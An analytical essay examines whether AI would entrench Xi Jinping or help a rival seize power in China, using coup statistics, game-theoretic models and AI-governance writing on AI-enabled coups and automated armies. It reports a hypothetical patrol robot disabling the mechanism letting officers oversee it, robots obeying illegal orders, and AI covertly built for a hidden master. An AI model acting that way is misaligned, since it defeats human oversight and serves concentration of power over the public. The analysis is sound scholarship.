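# AI and the Concentration of Power in China: Entrenchment of the Incumbent or Seizure by a Rival

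## China's leadership posts and the two ways power can become concentrated

Xi Jinping heads the Chinese Communist Party, the country's armed forces and the state, and no rule requires him to give up any of the three posts by a set date. The party has governed China since 1949 and lets no other party compete for power. Its police and army are now buying artificial intelligence (AI), including software that searches camera footage, robots that patrol streets and drones that need little human guidance. These systems do work that a ruler once had to ask people to do, and people can refuse, stall, leak or change sides. The change might make Xi safer, or it might give his rivals new ways to unseat him. Researchers studying this question have written a good deal about the party's hold over the public but very little about the leader's hold over the party.

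### Entrenchment, seizure and self-coup

"Concentration of power" can refer to different events. Entrenchment means that a ruling leader becomes harder to remove or constrain, as Xi did in 2018 when China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. Seizure means that someone who does not hold supreme power takes it by force, threat or stealth, as General Min Aung Hlaing did in Myanmar in February 2021 when his soldiers detained the country's elected leaders. In a self-coup, a leader in office unlawfully removes the checks on his power, as President Alberto Fujimori of Peru did in 1992 when he closed the congress with the army's backing.

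Writers on AI often treat seizing power and entrenching it as one problem, which makes some sense for a democracy. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes "power grabs" in which people use AI to take control of existing institutions. It treats entrenchment mainly as what follows, since whoever wins would probably use the same AI to secure the new regime. In China, the incumbent already controls the institutions, so the question of entrenchment arises before any seizure.

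*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a group that researches the consequences of advanced AI, separates coups from backsliding. This is closer to the distinction needed here. It defines a coup as military or other elites using force, or the threat of it, to take power, and cites more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010. In backsliding, a head of state works inside the political system to remove the checks on his power. At the extreme, backsliding ends in what the report calls an executive coup, which is close to a self-coup.

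A self-coup requires checks that a leader can escape only by breaking the law, such as independent courts and an opposition majority in the legislature. Xi faces very few such checks, and the removal of presidential term limits in 2018 shows that he can change an inconvenient rule lawfully. The argument about China is therefore mostly about entrenchment and seizure.

### The three posts

The general secretary leads the party and convenes the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior figures, and its smaller Standing Committee. Party committees have authority over ministries, courts and provincial governments, so a general secretary who controls the party's agenda and appointments also controls most of what the state does.

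The chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC) commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the party, not the government. The party and the state each have a CMC, normally with the same members. The president, as head of state, receives foreign leaders and signs laws and appointments that the legislature has approved, but the office gives him little other power.

Xi became general secretary and CMC chairman at the 2012 party congress, and president in March 2013, when the legislature next met. *After Xi*, a joint study by CSIS and the Lowy Institute written before the 2022 congress, ranks the presidency well below the other two posts.

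The careers of earlier leaders suggest that command of the army is the last post a Chinese leader gives up. Deng Xiaoping, who dominated Chinese politics after Mao Zedong's death, was never president or general secretary, but he chaired the CMC until 1989. Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, two party chiefs he had chosen, lost their positions in the late 1980s while he commanded the army. Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002 and the presidency in 2003 but kept the CMC chairmanship for about two years longer. His successor, Hu Jintao, spent his ten years in office contending with Jiang and Jiang's allies, then handed all three titles to Xi without delay.

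Titles do not fully determine who holds power, though. Deng remained the most powerful man in China after resigning his last major office because other powerful people kept deferring to him. Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen heir, had the titles but still lost out to Deng.

The custom of giving all three posts to one person began only in 1993. According to CSIS and the Lowy Institute, Deng let Jiang hold them all at once to protect him from challengers. The unwritten condition was that a leader with that much power would leave after two five-year terms.

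### The 2018 amendment

Deng put a two-term limit on the presidency into the 1982 constitution, one of several measures to prevent a return to the lifelong one-man rule of the Mao years. On 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, removed the limit by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions and one invalid ballot.

The delegates removed only the presidency's term limit. The offices of general secretary and CMC chairman had no formal term limit, so news reports overstate the change when they describe it, as they often do, as the abolition of Xi's term limits. If the delegates had voted the amendment down, Xi could still have lawfully remained head of the party and the army while someone else held the largely ceremonial presidency.

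The amendment mattered because one person customarily held all three posts, so the term limit on the presidency, the weakest of them, informally limited time in the other two. In early 2018 state media defended the change by arguing that the three offices must stay united. CSIS and the Lowy Institute point out that Xi could have kept them united by adding term limits to the party and military posts instead. He chose the option that let him stay, and began a third term as general secretary and CMC chairman in October 2022 and as president in March 2023.

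The near-unanimous vote is poor evidence of what the elite thought. The elite here are the senior party, government, police and military figures whose cooperation a leader needs. The same study describes shock and anger among some of them. Cai Xia, a former professor at the party's main training school, said in 2020 that Xi had sprung the change on the Central Committee, the body of senior officials from which the Politburo is drawn, and that no member present had dared to object. Cai had become a fierce critic of Xi, so her account is hostile. But if she is right, the vote reflected discipline, which can hide much opposition from outsiders and perhaps from Xi.

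Xi Jinping had left no obvious alternative to himself as leader. Observers had seen two younger officials as possible successors. Investigators detained one, Sun Zhengcai, on corruption charges in 2017, and the other, Hu Chunhua, failed to reach the Politburo Standing Committee later that year.

### Command of the army and the armed police

Power in the CMC belongs to the chairman personally. Under the "chairman responsibility system", based on the 1982 constitution, he bears overall responsibility for the commission's work. The other members advise him and carry out his decisions, but they do not outvote him. In the Politburo, by contrast, the party's rules call for collective leadership, and the general secretary's formal role is to convene meetings.

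Hu Jintao chaired the Central Military Commission under the same constitutional provision as Xi, but many analysts believe that his vice-chairmen ran much of the army in practice. Xi revived the chairman responsibility system as a test of loyalty, and the party wrote it into its charter in October 2017. An officer who builds up independent authority over promotions or operations now breaks a party rule.

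A second change, on 1 January 2018, gave the CMC sole command of the People's Armed Police, the main paramilitary force that China's leaders use against riots and large-scale unrest. Until then, the force also answered to the State Council, China's cabinet, which directed it through the Ministry of Public Security. Local leaders could in practice call on units stationed in their areas. The ordinary police, who do most of the daily surveillance, stayed under the ministry.

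The transfer entrenched the chairman by removing a lawful way for any ambitious provincial secretary or security minister to command armed men. But it also made him more dependent on a small group of commanders, because both the army and the force best placed to resist an army mutiny now take orders through them.

### What still constrains the leader

Xi's posts leave him little power to seize. "AI-Enabled Coups", a Forethought paper, lists heads of state among the people most likely to stage such a coup, but the case it describes is a president who must get around a legislature, courts and a constitution that limit him in practice. Xi already has the command that such a president would be seeking. If he used AI to increase his power further, that would nearly always count as entrenchment.

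Xi's authority still depends on other people obeying him, and they might not. The Central Committee formally elects the general secretary and decides who sits on the CMC, so in principle it could remove him from both posts. Xi needs its members to keep believing that resistance is hopeless, and he needs enough competent and willing people to run the institutions under him. Dismissing unreliable officials can leave those institutions short of people. By early 2026, a purge had left the CMC with two members, including Xi.

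A chairman who orders troops to clear a square or arrest a general also needs officers to relay the order and soldiers to carry it out. Forethought argues that human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been an important check on rulers throughout history, and that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. Automated forces (drones, robots and software that do the work of soldiers or police with few or no human operators) would affect this constraint more directly than any other.

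Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes how reports reach Beijing through layers of bureaucrats who have reasons to play down riots and exaggerate successes. If the leader has frightened his subordinates, they have even more reason to distort what they report, and he may learn of failures late and of conspiracies even later.

Xi's age is the constraint that AI seems least able to relieve. He turned 73 in June 2026, will be 74 at the next party congress in 2027, and has named no successor. The study by CSIS and the Lowy Institute opens by citing Myron Rush, a scholar of Soviet politics, who wrote in 1962 that every personal dictatorship will some day face a succession crisis, and that the crisis affects the years before it. Officials who expect a leader to die or weaken have to think about his successor, however secure he is against current rivals.

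### The two claims about AI

The entrenchment claim is that AI mainly strengthens whoever already rules China, because it supplies obedience and information that rulers used to get from unreliable people. The seizure claim is that automated security forces would let a faction (a group within the elite that acts together to gain or defend power) take over without first winning over large numbers of soldiers and officials. None of the best-known writers on the subject defends either claim in quite this form, though several come close to one or the other.

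Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, comes close to the entrenchment claim. In *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (2025), he argued that cheap Chinese language models make surveillance smarter and less expensive, and that this will probably keep the party in power for longer. His later essay on the surveillance state described two mechanisms: AI takes over tasks from human police, from analysing data to dispatching patrols, and it gives top leaders information that local officials have had no chance to edit.

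Weber does not think this makes the party invulnerable. He argues that ordinary people remain inventive and hard to predict, and that no number of cameras or robots will contain the unrest if the party fails to deliver prosperity. He also worries that the police will rely too heavily on systems they do not understand, or lose control of them. None of these dangers comes from a rival inside the leadership.

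Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made a stronger statement in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked the actors whose use of AI to hold or seize power worried him most. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, ahead of democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. He wrote that China combines AI capabilities second only to America's with an autocratic government and a working high-tech surveillance state. He judged that its rulers have "hands down the clearest path" to AI-enabled totalitarianism, and that this may even be the default outcome there.

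Amodei argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to the cruelty most people will agree to. An autocrat with powerful enough AI could do without those people. Autonomous drones could follow every citizen, and software could read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Other systems could persuade people one at a time or advise the ruler on strategy. Amodei was describing systems well beyond those that existed when he wrote, so his judgement is a forecast.

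Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, released in May 2026, repeats the core of this argument. *2028* calls the party the regime most able to use frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) to cement authoritarian rule, and says that AI may end such a regime's dependence on human enforcers. Both documents argue for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. That commercial interest is a reason to look for support elsewhere, though it does not refute the argument. Neither document offers evidence about relations inside the Chinese leadership.

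Amodei warns that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He raises this danger while discussing the limits democracies should set on their own governments, and he does not apply it to Chinese generals or to Xi. He says an AI-equipped autocracy would be hard to overthrow because the population would have no powerful AI of its own.

The closest support for the seizure claim is a paper Forethought published in April 2025, which states that advanced AI could help someone take over an autocratic state as well as a democratic one. The paper describes several risk factors, including AI systems covertly built to serve someone other than their official commander. However, it says little about China. Its scenarios involve presidents, legislatures and company executives, mostly in settings that resemble the United States, and its remedies are designed for democracies.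 Its argument also assumes AI far more capable than the systems that existed when it was published. A claim about Beijing would also need to establish which people in China could reach the software, the weapons and the chain of command.

The same authors provide some of the best support for the entrenchment claim. They argue that a ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems openly built to obey him alone would gain an unprecedentedly stable grip on power, and could then discard even the allies who had helped him gain it. On their account, power depends on whom the AI systems obey, which is determined by how the systems are designed and who has access to them. A Chinese leader and his rivals would both have strong reason to fight over that design and access.

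Both claims could also be true. Weber, Amodei and Anthropic write about the party and the population. Xi and the party are separate, although he has tried to make officials treat loyalty to him and loyalty to the party as the same thing. A general who deposed Xi could use a surveillance network to prevent protest as easily as Xi does. The party could therefore become almost impossible to overthrow from below while its leader became easier to replace from within.

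## How authoritarian leaders lose power

Since the Second World War, far more dictators have lost power to their own colleagues than to popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by non-constitutional means. He could clearly establish the cause for 303 of them.

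| What ended the leader's rule | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here are people from the leader's inner circle, government, army, or police. Svolik calls any forced removal of a leader by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. Coups outnumber every other cause of a leader's fall, even when he excludes leaders who lasted less than a year.

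Svolik's 68% figure excludes leaders who died naturally or left through an election, a hereditary succession or a vote by a ruling body, so it is not the chance that a dictator's career will end in a coup. In *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) estimate that about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the same period broke official rules or established conventions. Multiplying the two shares suggests that insiders forced out roughly 45% of all departing leaders.

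Removals of communist leaders are hard to place in these categories, because communist parties usually present them as decisions of the proper committee. Svolik counts Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 as a coup, although the Soviet Central Committee approved it. Under a stricter reading of Svolik's own rule about ruling bodies, Khrushchev's removal would not count as a coup.

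The threat from the public, on which Weber and Amodei concentrate, accounts for about a fifth of Svolik's cases. But surveillance of the public can also help protect a leader from insiders, because public unrest can turn them against him. In Romania in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. Protests then spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days soldiers had arrested him. A ruler who could have stopped the first crowd from forming might not have lost the army's support.

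Many of these coups took place during the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups now account for a smaller share of the autocrats who fall than they did then, and popular revolts for a larger one. They attribute part of this change to the new aims of Western governments after the Cold War. The 68% figure therefore probably overstates the danger from insiders today, though no comparable shift in Western policy affects who rules in Beijing.

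### How a leader outgrows his allies

The entrenchment claim is more convincing if there is a reason rulers become safer the longer they rule. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik, 2009) offers one, using a model of a dictator and his "ruling coalition", the allies who with him hold enough power to keep the regime in place.

The leader at first depends on these allies and shares power with them, but no court can enforce the arrangement. He is always tempted to break it because his office lets him gain power at their expense, for example by promoting his own followers or taking over a security unit that reported to someone else. The allies' only effective punishment is to overthrow him.

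A leader's allies can't easily punish him with a coup, because people who attempt one and fail usually lose everything. The allies also see only part of what the leader is doing. A new commander in the capital might be a routine appointment or the start of a takeover, and an ally who mistakes the first for the second risks his life to oppose a routine appointment. A leader who moves in small, ambiguous steps will therefore often go unpunished.

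A hypothetical example shows why timing matters. Suppose an ally's present position is worth 10 to him, a successful coup would be worth 15, and a failed one nothing. If a coup has a 60% chance of success, it is worth 9 on average, so he stays loyal. Now suppose the leader begins a manoeuvre that will reduce the value of the ally's position to 8. If the ally notices while a coup still has a 60% chance, it is worth more to him than submitting, so his threat to attempt one is credible. If he notices only after the manoeuvre is complete and the leader's new appointees have cut the chance to 50%, a coup is worth 7.5, so he submits even though he is worse off than before.

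Each time an authoritarian leader succeeds in taking power from his allies, he becomes stronger and his next attempt becomes safer. After several successes, his allies may no longer be able to threaten him credibly. Svolik calls such a leader "established" and one whose allies can still threaten him "contested". Svolik expects few leaders to become established, because each attempt carries a risk that the leader's allies will notice and move against him.

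In *And Then There Was One!*, Svolik (2012) describes how Joseph Stalin began as an obscure figure among better-known revolutionaries, defeated his rivals one after another, and eventually made the main Soviet institutions answer to him personally. Svolik also cites historians who say that Mao listened to interests within the system before 1958 but later overrode them.

Committees can slow this process down. When a politburo meets regularly and follows known rules, its members can learn what the leader is doing and compare what they have seen. This makes them less likely to launch a coup over a misunderstanding and makes it harder for the leader to take power unobserved. Svolik's example of this working was China under Jiang Zemin and his successor, and in 2012 he described Chinese leadership changes as regular and institutionalised. In 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term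 limit. That change weakens his example but supports fairly well his theory that rules bind a leader only while somebody is able and willing to punish him for breaking them.

AI could affect several parts of the model. Software that detected plots would lower the chance that a coup succeeds, and machines that did the work of officers would reduce the number of allies a leader needs. But if allies could use similar tools to monitor the leader, they would catch his manoeuvres earlier, while they could still credibly threaten a coup. In the model, the side with better information about the other has the advantage, and that side need not always be the leader.

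### Why allies may tolerate a leader they could defeat

Svolik treats the allies largely as a group, but they also have to trust one another. Gehlbach and colleagues explain a model by Daron Acemoglu and two co-authors in which each member of a ruling group has a certain amount of power. Any subgroup stronger than the rest can eliminate them, but nobody can credibly promise the survivors that the eliminations will stop.

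Suppose four people have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The weaker three have a combined power of 12, so they can and do eliminate the strongest. The remaining three can then coexist, because if any two removed the third, the stronger of that pair would eliminate the weaker. The review by Gehlbach and colleagues relates this example to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief whom the other leaders eliminated soon after Stalin died in 1953.

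Adding a leader with a power of 20 reverses the result. The other four have 22 between them and could defeat him, but the deputy with 10 will not join them because he can see that the other three would turn on him once the leader was gone. All five therefore keep their positions. A leader can be weaker than his colleagues combined and still be safe, as long as the most powerful of them has reason to fear the rest.

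In this example, if the leader's power rose only from 20 to 23, he would outweigh the other four combined and could discard them all, as Forethought fears a ruler with obedient machines would do. Real power can't be measured this precisely, and people inside a leadership disagree about who has how much. But the example shows why a modest gain for the leader might completely change his relations with the elite, while a similar gain for an ambitious deputy might only make his colleagues more afraid of him.

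### Whether time in office makes a leader safer

Svolik's model implies that the risk of a coup should fall the longer a leader stays in power. Some leaders lose power early while others gain enough to become established, so over time a growing share of those who remain are autocrats whom their inner circle can no longer threaten. When an established autocrat does leave, the cause should lie outside that circle. Svolik notes that a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, Stalin died of a stroke, and Fidel Castro retired after about half a century in power.

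These cases fit the theory, but Svolik chose them to illustrate it. Evidence that the average risk of a coup falls with time in office would not confirm the theory either, because the average can fall without any leader becoming safer. Suppose that half of all new dictators are weak and face a 20% risk of a coup each year, while the other half are strong and face a 2% risk. The average risk in the first year is 11%. After ten years, coups have removed most of the weak dictators, and the average risk among the survivors is about 4%, even though each survivor's own risk has not changed.

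Xi may have been strong from the start. The political scientists Andrew Leber, Christopher Carothers and Matthew Reichert argue that new leaders find it harder to consolidate power when retired leaders and party elders can still oversee them, as reported by the American public broadcaster PRI (2022). Jiang Zemin oversaw Hu Jintao in this way, but Xi had no such overseer. If that is why Xi has lasted, we can infer little from his long tenure about whether he is still getting stronger.

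How leaders came to power seems to matter to how long they last in other countries too. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a statistical study of coups and self-coups, found that leaders installed by coups had significantly shorter tenures than leaders who relied on self-coups. It also found that military regimes were especially vulnerable to coups. Both results suggest that some regimes and leaders are fragile for reasons present from the start.

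Xi has led the party for almost 14 years, but this is weak evidence that his risk of removal is low. A leader who faced a 5% risk of removal every year would have about an even chance of lasting that long, and one who faced a 2% risk would have about a 75% chance.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether Xi is a contested or an established autocrat. PRI notes that an autocrat restrained by an elite can look the same from abroad as one in full control. Xi's successful purges of senior figures suggest that he is established. *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, a doctoral thesis (Koga 2013), explains why a leader would want such purges. Eliminating a strong rival may provoke an immediate coup, but it leaves the remaining elite less able to punish the leader later. A purge that meets no resistance has therefore passed its most dangerous stage,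 though it may also mean that the leader felt threatened enough to risk a coup.

### How well the general pattern fits China

Few of the 205 coups in Svolik's data took place in a state like the People's Republic. The data include short-lived juntas and small states where a few hundred soldiers could capture the presidential palace and the radio station. China's ruling party has about 100 million members and has committees inside the army and every ministry. CSIS and the Lowy Institute noted that coups are rare in one-party communist regimes, and judged the chance of one against Xi to be exceedingly small unless a crisis struck the whole system.

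Anyone plotting to remove Xi would need to win over senior officers and security officials before Xi's security services found out, and any of the people approached might change their minds and report the plot. A formal challenge in the Politburo or the Central Committee faces a similar obstacle, because no member knows how many others would join in until one of them speaks against Xi.

The study also cites Daniel Mattingly, a Yale political scientist who analysed more than 10,000 PLA appointments. He found that, for high commands, Xi has favoured officers whose ethnic, class and ideological backgrounds make them unlikely to side with protesters against the regime. This looks more like protection against the army joining an uprising, as it did against Ceaușescu, than against a coup, because an officer who despises protesters may still want a different general secretary. CSIS and the Lowy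 Institute, however, present it as protection against a coup.

The party's origins also point towards stability. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, observe that regimes founded in rebellion, as the Chinese Communist Party's was, tend to be extremely durable. They argue that rebel leaders have to delegate control to their commanders to win the war, and that the resulting trust makes peacetime deals between them believable. But the commanders of China's civil war are dead, and Xi did not fight beside the generals he now appoints. A durable regime can also replace its leader. The Soviet party removed Khrushchev in 1964 and governed for another 27 years.

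There are few closer comparisons. In the Soviet Union and the People's Republic, the two largest communist party-states, colleagues have clearly displaced two sitting top leaders, Khrushchev and Hua Guofeng. That is two removals in about 146 years of combined rule, or roughly 1.4% a year. With only two events, sampling error allows a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 5%. The estimate also depends on who counts as the top leader.

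Chinese imperial history provides more cases, but they are less comparable to China today because emperors had no Leninist party to penetrate their armies. CSIS and the Lowy Institute cite research by Yuhua Wang of Harvard, who found that about half of 282 emperors in 49 dynasties were murdered, overthrown, or forced to abdicate or commit suicide. This record is mainly useful as evidence against the idea that Chinese political culture makes rulers secure.

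### A low yearly risk over many years

Even a small annual risk becomes substantial over a long reign. Suppose that Xi faces a 2% chance of removal by insiders every year. This assumed figure is close to the crude rate above, but nobody has measured the real one. If the risk stays constant and each year is independent of the last, his chance of avoiding removal for 15 years is 0.98^15, or about 74%. The chance that insiders remove him within those 15 years is therefore about 26%.

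| Yearly risk | Chance of removal within 15 years |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 2% | 26% |
| 5% | 54% |

A leader can thus look secure in any given year and still have a one-in-four chance of losing power to his colleagues over 15 years. An AI system that halved a 2% annual risk would cut the 15-year risk in the table from 26% to 14%. Xi would be much safer, but still far from assured of permanent rule.

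Xi's risk of losing power would rise during a lost war, an economic collapse or a serious illness, and fall in quiet periods. It may also rise because he has removed the expectation that he will step down. CSIS and the Lowy Institute cite research by Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein, who found that succession rules protect dictators from coups because ambitious colleagues who expect a turn in power have less reason to seize it early. Xi will be 88 in 15 years, so any full estimate of how long he will stay in power should include the chance that he dies in office.

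### How Hua, Hu and Zhao fell

Three men have lost the top party post since Mao's death without a conventional coup. Deng Xiaoping was behind all three removals.

Hua Guofeng had the strongest formal position of the three. By the end of 1976, after Mao's death and the arrest of the radical "Gang of Four", he was party chairman, chairman of the CMC and premier. Deng returned to office in 1977 and became the dominant figure within about two years. Hua gave up the premiership in September 1980. The Politburo criticised him at a series of meetings that winter, and in June 1981 the Central Committee replaced him as party chairman with Hu Yaobang and as CMC chairman with Deng. His rivals removed him without using troops, and he kept a seat on the Central Committee for another two decades.

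Hu Yaobang lost power faster. Student protests broke out in several cities in late 1986, and party elders blamed him for being too lenient. In January 1987 he resigned at an enlarged Politburo meeting that included elders who were not Politburo members. The decision formally belonged to the Central Committee, which confirmed the change only months later.

His successor, Zhao Ziyang, opposed using martial law against the much larger protests of spring 1989, but Deng decided to impose it. Troops cleared Tiananmen Square in early June, and the Central Committee dismissed Zhao about three weeks later. He remained under house arrest until his death in 2005. The army never had to move against Zhao personally, but everyone at the committee meeting knew that it had followed Deng's orders.

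In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), the historian Joseph Torigian argues that personal prestige, old grievances, the manipulation of rules and damaging information, and control of the army and police mattered more than policy or votes in the power struggles after Stalin and Mao. Many scholars had described these struggles as a kind of inner-party democracy, in which contenders competed for support by offering better policies and the winner had the votes. In Torigian's account, Hua and Deng disagreed about policy much less than the party's later history claims, and Deng won largely because veteran revolutionaries and soldiers held him in far higher regard.

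Votes sometimes matter, but the contenders also fight over which body gets to vote. In June 1957 most members of the Soviet Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, turned against Khrushchev. He insisted that only the full Central Committee could dismiss him, and the defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, used military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow. The Central Committee kept Khrushchev in power, though a vote in the Presidium alone would have removed him.

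The implications of these cases for Xi are less clear. Hu and Zhao were subordinates whom a more powerful man dismissed, so their cases are poor precedents for the removal of a supreme leader. Hua's is a better one, but he had been in charge for only a few years and faced a rival with decades of standing in the party and the army. No living Chinese politician has that kind of standing against Xi. On Torigian's account, this protects Xi better than any party rule does, and the protection does not depend on AI.

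Hua's fall also shows how difficult it might be to recognise a challenge in progress. When rumours of Xi's decline spread in mid-2025, the Lowy Institute (2025) argued that the evidence was thin and that a real threat to him would produce overt signs, as the falls of Mao's deputies Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao had. This scepticism was reasonable, but Liu and Lin were subordinates who fell out of favour with the supreme leader. Hua formally held that position himself, and he lost his power gradually over more than two years before he lost the last of his titles.

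Hua chaired the CMC throughout those years, but the officers looked to Deng because they knew and respected him. An automated force built to obey whoever held the chairman's credentials would have obeyed Hua instead.

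## Replacing soldiers, police and officials with machines

Xi depends on soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom can refuse orders, stall or leak information. If machines did their work and reliably obeyed him, he could stop worrying about their loyalty. This is the strongest argument that AI would entrench him, because it would strengthen him against the elite as well as the public.

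### Why rulers need willing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human cooperation. The paper is mainly about the risk that people everywhere could slowly lose influence to AI systems, but it applies the argument to dictatorships too. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, intelligence services and army, and this restrains the government. If it treats the security forces too badly, or harms too many of the people they come from, the forces could overthrow it or stand by while somebody else does. They can also refuse particular orders, either as whole organisations or as individual officers.

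A single refusal rarely stops a determined ruler. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the PLA's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. His superiors removed him, other officers led the 38th into the city, and a military court later sent him to prison. Deng Xiaoping could replace one general, but he could not have replaced most of them. He also could not be sure in advance how many would refuse, an uncertainty that an army of obedient machines would have removed.

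Civilian officials have quieter ways to resist. Forethought points out that government employees use discretion when they carry out a leader's directives, and sometimes refuse or expose orders they consider illegitimate. AI systems that replaced them could carry out directives exactly as given and keep them secret.

Anthropic's *2028* warns that AI may free authoritarian rulers from their dependence on human enforcers. Its main present-day example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Anthropic says this enabled repression on a scale that humans alone could not have achieved. That may well be right, but people still made the arrests and guarded the detention camps. Xinjiang is evidence that machines let each enforcer control more people, but not that a state can do without enforcers.

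### Singular loyalty

Forethought uses the term "singular loyalty" for AI systems openly built to obey one person or a small group. A ruler has to earn and keep an officer's allegiance, but such a system would obey him by design.

Forethought does not expect AI systems to be this obedient by default, since armies and governments would face pressure to make them follow the law as well as orders. But leaders would push for systems that obey them personally, and a war or other emergency would leave less time for checks. Rules for when a machine should refuse an order are also difficult to write, especially if authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders.

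A Chinese leader would face less of this pressure. The chairman responsibility system already gives Xi personal command of the armed forces, so an engineer who built a drone to put the chairman's orders above everyone else's would be following party rules. Forethought calls military AI that answers to one person a "flawed command structure", but in China it would be close to the official one. Any resistance would probably come from commanders who stood to lose influence, and who could present their objections as concerns about reliability or safety.

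An AI workforce's loyalty could also outlast that of any human supporter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges of very rapid AI progress, suggests that a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. The stored copy would not change over time, whereas generals can become less loyal as they age, develop grievances or befriend other generals.

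Kulveit and colleagues list similar attractions for a government that values control. They write that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build independent power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of conviction. These advantages depend heavily on that condition. Weber imagines a patrol robot that has learned from experience to pursue people very efficiently. If a human officer told it to hold back, it might treat the instruction as an obstacle and disable the mechanism that lets officers oversee it. The example is speculative, but it shows how a machine could be a bad guard without seeking political power.

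Forethought's paper assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can do everything a soldier does. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At that price, robots could replace soldiers at far lower cost, but only once engineers had made them as capable.

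### What it takes to keep a guard loyal

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and automation might change it.

Suppose that a guard is deciding whether to join a coup. Let *p* be the chance that the coup succeeds, *V* the value of success to him, and *L* what he loses if it fails. Joining is then worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If *w* is his reward for staying loyal, he stays loyal when

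*w* ≥ *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Suppose, for illustration, that *V* = 100 and *L* = 50. If the coup has a 10% chance of success, joining it is worth 10 − 45 = −35, so the guard would stay loyal without any reward, even if the ruler treated him rather badly. If the chance is 50%, joining is worth 50 − 25 = 25, and the ruler has to give him at least that much to keep him loyal.

| Chance that the coup succeeds | Smallest reward that keeps the guard loyal |
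|---|---|
| 10% | −35 |
| 33% | 0 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 85 |

Each time the ruler replaces a guard with a machine, one person drops out of this calculation, because the prize and the reward don't motivate a machine. The people who command the machines remain in it, and their chance of success may rise.

A conventional coup needs many people to keep a secret and then do their part. If a plot needs ten people, each independently has an 80% chance of doing both, and nothing else can go wrong, it succeeds with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. If automation reduces the number of people needed to three, the probability rises to 0.8^3, or about 51%. The reward needed to keep each of them loyal rises from below zero to a little over 25.

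The ruler might still be better off, because three people take less to reward than thousands. But rewards work less well as a commander's chance of taking over approaches certainty. A commander with a 90% chance would need a reward worth 85, which is almost as good as ruling. The ruler could threaten harsher punishments, or choose commanders whom nobody else would accept as leader and who would therefore gain less by taking over. He could also divide control of the machines so that no commander could use them alone.

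A ruler could keep command of the machines entirely to himself. He would then no longer rely on commanders, but he would still rely on the engineers who build, repair and update the machines, and who might be able to change whom the machines obey. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore lists automated armies both as a way for a dictator to cement his power and as something that could make coups more likely.

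### How outside threats affect a general's loyalty

The loyalty condition leaves out any enemy besides the plotters. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) adds one, which can be a foreign army or a rebellion at home. A general who seizes power must then face that enemy himself, and if it defeats him, he loses everything he has gained. This changes the usual conclusion. Most scholars had assumed that a serious threat raises the risk of a coup, because the ruler has to strengthen the army to meet it.

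This example uses their formulas with invented numbers. Ruling the country is worth 100 to a general, and his present post is worth 40. Attempting a coup subtracts 20 from his payoff whether or not it works, and his army gives him an 80% chance of success. Suppose first that the outside threat is weak, so that his army would defeat it 80% of the time. Loyalty is then worth 80% of 40, or 32. He has a 64% chance of winning both fights, so a coup is worth 64 minus 20, or 44, and he rebels.

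If his army has only a 25% chance of defeating the threat, loyalty is worth 10 to him and a coup is worth nothing, because his 20% chance of winning both fights only just makes up for what he would lose by attempting it. He stays loyal, since he would probably take the palace and then lose it to the enemy.

McMahon and Slantchev show that in their model, no coup ever happens if the ruler knows how serious the threat is, because she can always work out how strong an army would tempt the general and give him a slightly weaker one. That army may be too weak to deal with the threat. A coup becomes possible only when the general knows more about the threat than she does. She may then overestimate it and make him strong enough to overthrow her, with no enemy to make him hesitate. If she underestimates it, her army is loyal but unprepared.

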